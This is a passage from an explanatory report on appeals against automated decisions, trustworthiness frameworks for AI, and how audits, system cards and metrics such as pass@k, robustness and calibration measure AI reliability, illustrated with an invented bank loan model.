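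Many rulings against platforms may not show whether the platform's decision was right. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the larger dispute bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, accepted 12,400 and decided about 10,300, taking 65 days on average. In 7,378 of those decisions, it found for the user by default because the platform had failed to hand over the disputed content. It examined the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them. The reversal rate is therefore 59 per cent for the cases it examined, or 88 per cent including defaults.

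Defaults were most common in disputes about suspended accounts, where people had the most to lose. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but received the content it needed for a proper review in fewer than 150. It overturned about a third of those decisions.

A ruling in the user's favour may also change nothing, since platforms don't have to follow it. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a German dispute body where some of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases, again including many where the platform had not supplied the content. The eventual outcome matched its view in about 90 per cent of cases at TikTok but only about 13 per cent at Meta's platforms. Fewer than 7 per cent of those who complained about Meta got what they wanted. A count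 of reversals should therefore include the posts and accounts that platforms restored, not the rulings.

### Health insurance in the United States

Records from US health insurance have better denominators for calculating appeal rates. Many older Americans get their public Medicare cover through private Medicare Advantage plans, whose insurers must approve some treatments in advance. Insurers increasingly use software, including AI, in these reviews, but the published figures don't separate denials that involved AI from those that didn't.

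Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, a count by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals partly or fully succeeded. Multiplying the two rates shows that appeals partly or fully overturned 9.3 per cent of all denials, so about nine in ten stood.

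If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least 9.3 per cent of the denials were wrong. The figure would be about 80 per cent if the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, but there's no reason to assume that they were, because doctors are more likely to appeal when the case is strong. The records are compatible with almost any figure in between.

Even the lower figure is uncertain, because an insurer may have been right to deny a request based on the documents it had. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that a high reversal rate could mean that insurers should have approved the requests initially, or that the requests lacked documents that were later supplied with the appeal. In the second case, the appeal still helps the patient, but by completing the file rather than correcting a misjudgement.

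According to the same publication, the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed standard denials in 2025. This isn't necessarily a fall from 80.7 per cent, because the newer figure covers fewer insurers, leaves out urgent requests and weights insurers by enrolment. Rates ranged from 40 per cent at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90 per cent at Centene. Insurers must publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports 0 per cent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

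Outside scrutiny may also affect the reversal rate. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Insurers reversed 47 per cent of appealed denials in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has this automatic review. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers look harder at an appeal when they know someone else will check it. If so, a high reversal rate is partly a sign of a good appeals process.

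### Account bans by AI companies

AI companies also make contestable decisions when they ban users. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans for the second half of 2024.

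| Decisions | Number | Share contested | Reversal rate | Reversals as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusals in the invented example | 1,000 | 1.9% | 53% | 1% |
| TikTok moderation, second half of 2025 | 169 or 259 million | 9% or 6% | 46% | 4% or 3% |
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 81% | 9% |
| Anthropic bans, second half of 2024 | 1.1 million | 3.3% | 4% | 0.1% |
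| Anthropic bans, first half of 2026 | 11.4 million | 3.5% | 11% | 0.4% |

Anthropic's bans rose tenfold between the two periods. The share appealed barely changed, but the reversal rate more than doubled. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, it may have reviewed appeals more carefully, or the people who appealed may have had better cases. Some appeals in each period will concern bans from the previous one. Some banned accounts may belong to spammers who open new accounts instead of appealing, and for those accounts a low share of appeals is no cause for concern. The published totals don't separate such accounts from those of ordinary customers or show how many bans an automated system imposed without human involvement.

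Definitions can distort these shares too. OpenAI classifies warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against one piece of content, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Dividing appeals by suspensions would therefore include people who only received warnings, and who had lost nothing and had little reason to appeal.

### Robodebt: successful appeals and an uncorrected fault

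In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people had a right to appeal and some won, but the government kept making the same error. The scheme used automated arithmetic, not machine learning. From 2015, the department that paid social security benefits compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or other proof, the department spread the annual income evenly over the year and demanded repayment on that basis.

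Suppose a student earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden $13,000 from the department and gets a bill. To contest the bill, she may need payslips from an employer she left years ago.

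In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". People could ask the department to review a debt and then appeal to an independent tribunal. From 2017, some tribunal members ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove that a person owed anything. The department did not challenge these rulings at the tribunal's higher level, where the decisions would have been public. It dealt with the individual debts and kept using averaging for everyone else. It stopped only in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2021, the court approved a settlement and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

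Each of those tribunal rulings would count as a success in a table of reversals, but each corrected only one debt and left the method unchanged. A better statistic for such cases would be the time between the first reversal on a given ground and the correction of the underlying fault. For Robodebt, that took more than two and a half years. The bank could work this out from the reasons it records for its reversals.

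### Do human reviewers correct the machine or repeat it?

In the invented example, reviewers reverse nine of the ten errors that reach them. Experiments suggest that this rate may be optimistic. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram had a suggestion next to it, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

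The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy also fell, from 82 to 46 per cent. All of them had the image and could have graded it without help.

People may defer to advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In two experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants, some people saw an algorithm's prediction and others saw an equivalent one from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more readily. If that holds for loan reviews, a reviewer who tends to repeat a model's mistakes would tend to repeat a loan officer's too.

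Research on real decisions has found a more encouraging result. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a model's risk score when deciding which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The researchers worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the score they saw when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

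The results may differ because the hotline staff had information of their own. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so a mistaken score could conflict with something they already knew. The radiologists had only the image and the suggestion. A loan reviewer who has only the bank's file is more like the radiologists, and seeing the applicant's payslip would make him more like the hotline staff. This comparison is an inference from two quite different jobs, and none of these studies involved a person contesting a decision. An applicant who explains what went wrong might make the error easier to spot, or might make the reviewer defensive on the bank's behalf.

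When reviewers see the AI's output also seems to matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had participants judge defendants in simulated criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support harmed participants' judgements more when they saw it before forming their own view than when they saw it afterwards. A bank could apply this by hiding the score until the reviewer has written down a provisional view. The reviewer would still know from the appeal itself that the bank had refused the applicant. To hide that too, the bank could mix contested files with new applications and have the reviewer decide them all in the same way.

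### Planting known errors

The researchers in the mammography experiment could count the errors that radiologists missed because the researchers had planted those errors. A bank can test its own appeals process the same way. Airports also use this method to test screeners, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

For instance, the bank could copy 200 old files whose correct outcome it has verified. In 100 of them, it would lower the recorded salary enough to cause a refusal and attach the true payslip as an appeal. The other 100 would be correct refusals with appeals that contain nothing new. The bank would mix all 200 into the reviewers' normal work. Suppose the reviewers reverse 60 refusals in the first group and 5 in the second.

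The bank now knows that its reviewers miss 40 per cent of such errors and wrongly reverse 5 per cent of sound refusals, which it could not have learned from its appeal records. It can use these rates to estimate how many real appeals were justified. If reviewers reverse 65 refusals out of 200 real appeals, the number of justified appeals, w, must satisfy 0.6w + 0.05(200 − w) = 65, which gives w = 100. So about half of the appeals were justified, and the bank rejected 40 people who should have won but whom its records do not distinguish from people with no case.

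This calculation assumes that real errors are about as easy to spot as the planted ones, which may well be false. The bank can easily plant a wrong salary, but it's much harder to plant a case in which the model undervalues self-employed income, because the bank would first have to know that the model does so and what the right answer is. Reviewers may also be more careful if they suspect a test. The bank should use copies of applications so that no real applicant is falsely refused or waits longer.

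The bank also can't use planted errors to find out how many wrongly refused people never appeal. To estimate that, it needs to re-examine a random sample of uncontested refusals. In the invented example, 981 people did not appeal, and 90 of them had been wrongly refused. If reviewers checked 200 of these files and caught every error, they would find about 18 and estimate that 9 per cent of uncontested refusals are wrong. With a sample of that size, the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 13 per cent. To check recorded salaries, the bank would have to ask applicants for payslips, since its own files would contain the same mistake, and some applicants won't reply. Reviewers would also miss some errors, which would make the estimate too low unless the bank used the results from the planted files to correct it.

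## What must a system do to deserve trust?

An appeal can correct a refusal only after the bank has made it. Before then, the bank must decide whether its model is good enough to use, and the loan officer must decide how much to rely on it. Three official documents describe the qualities they should look for.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group drew up, set seven requirements. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics. *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" and gives fifteen characteristics as examples.

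| Quality | European Commission's expert group | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and accuracy | Part of technical robustness | The base for everything else | Listed |
| Safety and security | Part of technical robustness | Two characteristics | Listed |
| Privacy | Listed, with data governance | Listed | Listed |
| Transparency | Listed, includes explanations | Listed, with explainability separate | Listed, without explainability |
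| Fairness | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Human control | Listed | Mentioned under safety | Listed as controllability |
| Benefit to society and the environment | Listed | Not a separate characteristic | Not listed |
| Accountability | Listed | Listed, with transparency | Listed |
| Redress | Part of accountability | Mentioned under transparency | Not listed |

The three agree on most of the technical qualities, though not independently, because NIST takes its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from the ISO/IEC document. They differ more on obligations to the people a system affects. ISO/IEC's list leaves out fairness, although the list is open and a bank could add it. Its definition also depends on whose expectations count, which is a more serious difficulty. The bank's shareholders expect few defaults and the applicant expects a fair assessment, and a model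 could meet one expectation without meeting the other. The wording is general partly because a group within ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two bodies' joint committee on information technology, produced it by collecting contributions and distilling what they had in common.

The definition requires verifiability, which for ISO/IEC includes being measurable and demonstrable through objective evidence. A bank that merely asserts its model is fair has not met this requirement. NIST adds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. That counts against adding up scores for separate qualities, as the Contestability Assessment Score does.

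All three sources give contestability little space. The EU group asks for accessible redress under accountability, and its full guidelines also treat the ability to contest a decision as part of fairness. NIST's chapter mentions redress once, as something that often depends on transparency. NIST's full framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, also recommends ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. The closest ISO/IEC property is controllability, which means that a person or another outside agent can intervene in how a system works. A bank with no appeals process could satisfy that by giving an officer an override button. None of the three specifies who must review a contested decision or when the reviewer must reverse it.

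These texts have changed little since. ISO/IEC closed a review of its vocabulary in December 2025, and the 2022 edition is still the published one. NIST is revising its framework. Standards for showing that a claim is true have changed more. One from ISO (2025) gives companies in a supply chain a common format for stating what they expect of a product and what they can prove about it. It isn't specific to AI, but a bank could use it to make a credit agency state how often it checks its records. The standards that will support the EU's AI Act matter more to lenders, because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. The European standards bodies released a draft on quality management for public comment only in October 2025, and such delays were one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

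### Turning a quality into a requirement

An engineer learns almost nothing from the requirement "the model should be fair." To make it testable, a bank has to specify which use of the model the requirement covers, how it will measure fairness, and what happens if the model fails.

| Part of the requirement | What the bank could write |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Personal loans of up to $20,000 for adults who apply online |
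| Measurable property | In each ethnic group, the gap between the share of borrowers who repay and the model's average estimate for them |
| Threshold | At most 3 percentage points in any group |
| Test before release | Compare estimates with outcomes on past loans that the developers did not use in training |
| Monitoring after release | Repeat the comparison every quarter, and check early missed payments every month |
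| Who acts on failure | The head of credit risk, by name, who must start manual review of the affected group's refusals within five days and can withdraw the model |

Suppose the model gives borrowers from one minority an average repayment chance of 84 per cent, but 90 per cent of them repay. It underestimates the group's repayment rate by 6 percentage points and fails the test. If the same gap holds for people the bank refused, a refused applicant with an estimated chance of 76 per cent has an actual chance of about 82 per cent, which is above the bank's threshold of 80 per cent.

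That "if" is a weakness, because the bank sees repayment only from people it lent to. Small groups are another problem. With 400 minority borrowers, a repayment rate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which is as large as the gap the bank will accept. A measured gap of 2 points could therefore reflect a true gap of zero or of 5 points. The bank would need about 3,600 borrowers to cut the margin to 1 point, so a small lender may have to pool several years of loans or admit that it cannot yet tell how large the gap is.

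The choice of property is also debatable. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score which is accurate on average in every group generally can't also give good payers the same average score whatever their group, and do the same for defaulters. The exceptions are when the groups repay at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly. So a model could pass the bank's test and still look unfair by another reasonable measure. There is also no calculation that shows the limit should be 3 points and not 2. NIST leaves both metrics and thresholds to human judgement, which is probably unavoidable, so the bank should record who chose them and why.

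### When privacy and fairness conflict

Nobody can check the model for this kind of unfairness unless the bank collects its borrowers' ethnic origin. The GDPR treats that as sensitive data, and many applicants would rather not tell a lender.

The bank could ask applicants for their ethnicity after the decision, make the answer voluntary, and have an outside body store it apart from the loan files. However, the people who answer may not be typical. The bank could instead guess ethnicity from surnames and addresses, which spares people the question but mislabels some of them and gives the bank a sensitive guess about everyone. Adding random noise to the data protects individuals but widens the margin of error, especially for small groups. NIST similarly warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy where data are sparse and so affect decisions about fairness.

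NIST says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but not resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. It wants the resolution to be transparent and justifiable but doesn't say who should decide. Legislators have to set the outer limits, and they have set them differently. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they restrict access to the data and later delete them. US federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about ethnicity for ordinary consumer credit but require many mortgage lenders to record it. Within those limits, the bank's board should decide, rather than whichever data scientist writes the test, since the bank answers for both a data leak and a discriminatory model. The board should hear from the groups concerned before it decides, and publish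 its reasons.

### From test results to a case for using the model

A decision to use a model needs more support than a test result. An assurance case sets out the whole argument for the decision. It starts from a claim about a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers have long used such cases for railways, nuclear plants and offshore platforms.

For the loan model, the top claim might be that it is fair enough for online personal loans of up to $20,000. This would rest on at least four smaller claims: that past borrowers resemble today's applicants, that estimates match repayment in each group, that monitoring would detect a change, and that somebody would respond to it. Test results support the second claim. The first might rest on a comparison of incomes and occupations, and it fails if the bank has just begun to advertise to students. A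 good case also lists what would prove it wrong, so a reviewer can challenge specific points in the argument instead of forming a general impression.

Assurance cases can go badly wrong when the people who write them already believe the conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case, completed the year before the fire, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. A bank that has used a model for years without obvious trouble could make the same mistake.

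An audit brings in someone with less stake in the result, but what an auditor can find depends heavily on access. Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss a lot, and that they should also be able to examine a model's internals, its training data and the developer's own test results. At the bank, an auditor who could only submit inputs and read outputs could discover that the model undervalues self-employed income, but would need the data to learn whether the cause was a recording error or a real pattern in repayment.

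Even a legal duty to commission audits may produce few that the public can read. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only some tools and largely lets employers decide whether theirs are covered. But a jobseeker can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is exempt or ignored the law.

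Certification goes a step further, with a body attesting that a system or an organisation's procedures meet a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's procedures, such as assessing risks and assigning responsibilities. A bank that manages its loan model in the prescribed way could therefore be certified even if the model is poor. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the certifying bodies since 2025.

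Much of what looks like certification is self-assessment. The EU expert group turned its seven requirements into a checklist in 2020, and developers and deployers fill it in themselves. The AI Act also lets providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the required conformity assessment themselves. They must keep technical documentation that authorities can demand, but nobody independent has to examine the model before a bank uses it to refuse people credit.

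Evidence can also determine how much authority a system gets, not just whether it is used. Aviation regulators let airlines fly twin-engine aircraft further from the nearest airport as the engines prove reliable. The bank could likewise run its model silently alongside officers for six months, then let it approve clear cases, and let it refuse people only after it had passed its tests at the earlier stages.

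### The centre for calibrated trust at Carnegie Mellon

The US Department of Defense has funded work on combining evidence about a system with evidence about its users. The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) began in 2023 as a partnership between the department's research and engineering office and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Mezzacappa and colleagues describe its job as helping to ensure that AI systems are safe, reliable and trustworthy before the department gives them to users in critical situations. According to Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, an army armaments laboratory was assigned to develop standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons.

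In April 2025, Andrew Mellinger and three colleagues published CaTE's guidebook, which makes recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that incorporate machine learning. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a set of research notes, the guidebook emphasises both the trustworthiness of the system and the trust of its operator. Distinguishing the two is sound practice because a weapon could pass every technical test and still be dangerous if its operator expects too much of it.

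The guidebook describes what developers should do, but it is not evidence that any particular weapon has passed an evaluation. CaTE also focuses on the system's operator, so a bank that copied CaTE's approach would learn nothing about how well its own appeals work.

### What AI companies promise and what others check

The large AI companies mostly present their evidence in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and which risks they found. The format grew out of "model cards", a short form of documentation that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A system card can contain three kinds of statement. The first is a promise, such as "We will not release a model that crosses this threshold". The second is a score on the company's own test, which is a measurement by an interested party. The third is a result from an outside evaluator, which serves as a check, though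 its quality depends on the terms of the evaluation.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, an American non-profit, access to some models before release. Outside evaluators like these can contradict a developer's account, which self-reporting cannot do. But under voluntary arrangements, the company largely decides how long they get, what they may examine and sometimes what they may publish. Readers therefore learn little from a system card that credits an outside evaluator without reporting what the evaluator had access to.

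Mehrotra and colleagues explain why self-reporting is likely to fall short even when nobody lies. If users trust a product too much, the provider would have to publish information that lowers their trust, and lose sales as a result. The researchers think companies are unlikely to deliberately design signals showing that their own products are mediocre.

California has made some of these promises legal duties. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can be fined for false statements. As passed in 2025, however, the law didn't require an independent audit, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by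 saying so.

If a bank's agent uses a general language model to read payslips for loan applications, the model's system card may cover cyberattacks at length but omit how often the model reads a 4 as a 3. The bank has to test that itself, because reading payslips is the bank's stated use, not the developer's.

### What researchers study and what they verify

Academic research might supply the missing checks, but the review by Mehrotra and colleagues suggests that it rarely does. They found 241 articles containing the word "trustworthiness" in the proceedings of AIES and FAccT, the two AI ethics conferences, and kept the 43 that contributed to understanding it. They then recorded which qualities each paper associated with trustworthiness. Transparency appeared in 21 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, controllability in five, and reliability and safety in only three each.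 (They present these as ISO dimensions, though explainability is not on ISO/IEC's own list.)

NIST makes "valid and reliable" the base of trustworthiness, so the order looks reversed. The order partly reflects the venues, since people who work on reliability often publish in engineering journals. It also reflects vocabulary, since a paper can measure how often a system is right without calling this reliability, and the word "accuracy" occurs frequently in the full texts. The count is therefore better evidence of what these authors emphasise than of what they ignore.

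Verifying a system means confirming with objective evidence that it has the qualities claimed for it, and validating it means doing so under real conditions of use. Of the 43 papers, 34 gave no explicit account of doing either. Of the other nine, five used surveys, two used studies with domain experts, and one used interviews followed by a survey. These methods can establish whether people find a system trustworthy, but a survey of loan officers would not reveal that the model underestimates a minority by 6 points. Some of the 34 papers were theoretical and had no system to verify, so the figure somewhat overstates the failure, but two-thirds of the 43 were empirical.

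### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the EU expert group, wrote in 2019 that only people can be trustworthy and that calling machines trustworthy is conceptual nonsense. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, and Swiss researchers had already commented on the draft guidelines under the title *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*.

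Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours supposedly relied on his daily walk to set their clocks. If he had skipped it one day, he would have let them down but not betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Betrayal requires someone who could have recognised an obligation and met it. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies this distinction to AI and argues that people can rely on a model but can't trust it in the full sense, because it has no motives and can't answer for what it does. Ryan also worries that calling machines trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use them. A bank might do this by telling an applicant, "our trustworthy system declined you."

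One reply is that we can trust things that aren't agents. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that trusting something can mean no longer stopping to question it. A climber trusts her rope in this sense, and an officer who has stopped checking a model's scores trusts the model. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi and colleagues instead define trust in an AI system as the expectation that it will keep to a particular "contract", such as a stated level of accuracy. That trust is warranted only if the system is able to keep the contract. The requirement for the loan model could serve as such a contract.

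The critics seem right that a model can't betray anyone and that the bank must remain accountable for the refusal. Most of the requirements on the official lists still apply, though. If the bank replaced "trustworthy" with "fit to rely on" throughout its documents, it would still have to show that the model's estimates match repayment and that its data are secure. Someone who accepts all of those tests is objecting only to the word "trustworthy". The word causes trouble when it is taken to include benevolence and integrity, which no test of the software can establish.

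The sociotechnical objection is that judging the software alone misses most of what can go wrong, because the institutions around it decide what it is for and whose complaints count. Mehrotra and colleagues add that researchers seldom examine who gets to define trustworthiness, and that a firm can meet procedural requirements without dealing with the reasons people distrust it. Knowles and Richards argue in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) that the public can't inspect individual systems and should not have to, and instead needs a regulatory system that visibly works, with documentation written for auditors. Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose European policy manager belonged to the EU expert group, argued in *Laying down the law on AI* that voluntary guidelines could only be a first step.

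The official accounts don't really contradict this. NIST describes all its characteristics as attributes of a social and technical system together, and ISO/IEC applies its definition to organisations as well as products. A stronger objection is that broader judgements are harder to test. A verdict on the model, the bank, the regulator and the market together might be too vague to prove wrong. It could also let a respected institution's reputation excuse a bad model. Mehrotra and colleagues concede that there is no ground truth for combining separate qualities into one value. They also acknowledge that compliance, though a flawed motive, is often why this work gets funded.

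But institutions can be tested too. The bank has named a person who must begin manual reviews within five days of a failed fairness check. An auditor could feed the monitoring system a false result showing a gap of 6 points, without telling anyone in the credit department, and check on the sixth day whether the reviews have begun.

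## How is a system's actual reliability measured?

To judge whether a loan officer trusts the bank's model too much, we need to know how reliable the model is. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain why this definition is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by unacceptable means, nobody can list in advance all the requests it will receive, and the software around it keeps changing. The definition is easier to apply to the bank's scoring model, because every application has the same fields. The agent that reads payslips for the bank falls somewhere between the scoring model and an agent that handles open-ended requests.

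### Accuracy on test cases

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a system gets right. To measure it for the payslip agent, staff could read 1,000 payslips themselves and compare their figures with the agent's. If the agent gets 900 salaries right, its accuracy is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

The result depends on which payslips the staff picked. Suppose the agent reads 95 per cent of clean scans correctly but only 70 per cent of phone photos. If one payslip in five is a photo, its accuracy is 90 per cent. If the bank then launches a phone app and half the payslips arrive as photos, accuracy falls to 82.5 per cent, although the agent has not changed. Accuracy also counts all errors alike. Reading $42,000 as $41,990 is harmless, but reading it as $32,000 can lead the bank to refuse the loan.

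### Consistency across repeated runs

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at the same task in the next. Two hypothetical systems might both have an average success rate of 80 per cent. System A always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks and fails the rest, while System B has an 80 per cent chance of solving any task each time it tries. The table shows what happens if each system attempts a randomly chosen task five times.

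| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five runs | 80% | 33% |

The last figure for System B is 0.8 to the fifth power. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k, and the chance of k successes in k runs pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes pass@k as showing whether a system can complete a task after retries, and pass^k as showing whether its success is reproducible.

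The bank would probably prefer System A, because its staff could learn which payslips it misreads and handle those themselves. An applicant whose payslip System A misreads is worse off, because sending it again will never help. With System B, sending it again would probably work, but a correct second reading can hide the original mistake from a reviewer.

Real systems fall between the two. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on tasks that involve operating a computer. *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because it was likely to expose variation, on coding. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared Astra with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 100 programming tasks written by engineers from the talent network Toptal.

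| System and test | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, computer use | 88% | 84% |
| GLM-5.1, coding | 97% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet, agent tasks | 28% | 14% |
| Astra, ExpertCrowd-SWE | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, ExpertCrowd-SWE | 47% | 9% |

Astra behaves almost like System A when it operates a computer but much less so on the programming tasks, so consistency depends on both the model and the kind of task. Toptal chose its tasks to be hard for current models, so there are few that any model solves every time. The programming results also show that the choice of measure can decide which system looks better. Opus 5.5 solves more tasks at least once, Astra solves more every time, and their average scores, which include partial credit, don't differ significantly.

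Testers often respond to unstable results by repeating the runs, but this reduces only one source of error. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of a measured success rate as (τ² + σ²)/M, where M is the number of tasks, τ² is how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and σ² is the average noise in each task's measured rate, which shrinks as runs increase. With 100 random tasks and one run each, both imaginary systems have a margin of error of about 8 points. Five runs per task cut System B's margin to 3.5 points, but System A's stays at 8 because repeating a task it always solves adds no information. Testers need more tasks instead, and those tasks have to resemble the work the system will do.

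The noise can be large relative to the differences that companies advertise. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54 per cent of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from run-to-run noise rather than from how the agents were set up. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, on a popular test with 500 programming tasks, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the whole test and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

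### Robustness to changed conditions

To measure robustness, testers change something that shouldn't matter and see whether accuracy falls. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models this way on two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline. They made tools fail at random with a probability of 20 per cent, changed the format of dates and the names of data fields, and reworded each instruction in five ways. Their robustness score is accuracy under the change divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1.

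Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well. They varied much more when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, which is surprising because a broken tool seems like the harder problem. At the bank, an agent might keep working through a database outage but misread a salary because an officer wrote "yearly pay" instead of "annual income".

Because the score is a ratio of two averages, it can miss changes in which tasks an agent solves. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, it still scores a perfect 1. The bank would also have to test changes that matter to its own work. For the scoring model, the important one is probably a recession, which rewording instructions can't simulate.

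### Calibration of stated confidence

Many systems report how confident they are in an answer. Suppose the payslip agent does this for each of 1,000 readings. Its confidence is calibrated if the readings it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for other levels of confidence. This differs from calibrated trust, which is about a person's attitude rather than the system's own estimates.

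| Stated confidence | Readings | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 546 | 91% | 4 points |
| 80% | 300 | 219 | 73% | 7 points |
| 60% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 5 points |

The agent is overconfident in the top two rows and underconfident in the last. The usual summary is the average gap weighted by the number of readings, which here is 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 points.

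Testers also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct readings from wrong ones, because a system can have a small gap without its confidence being useful. The agent got 830 of the 1,000 readings right, so if it had reported 83 per cent confidence every time, its gap would have been zero, but an officer could not have used the confidence to decide which payslips to check. To measure discrimination, testers take every pair of one correct and one wrong reading and count how often the correct one had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The score for the readings in the table is 68 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean that confidence was no guide to which readings were correct.

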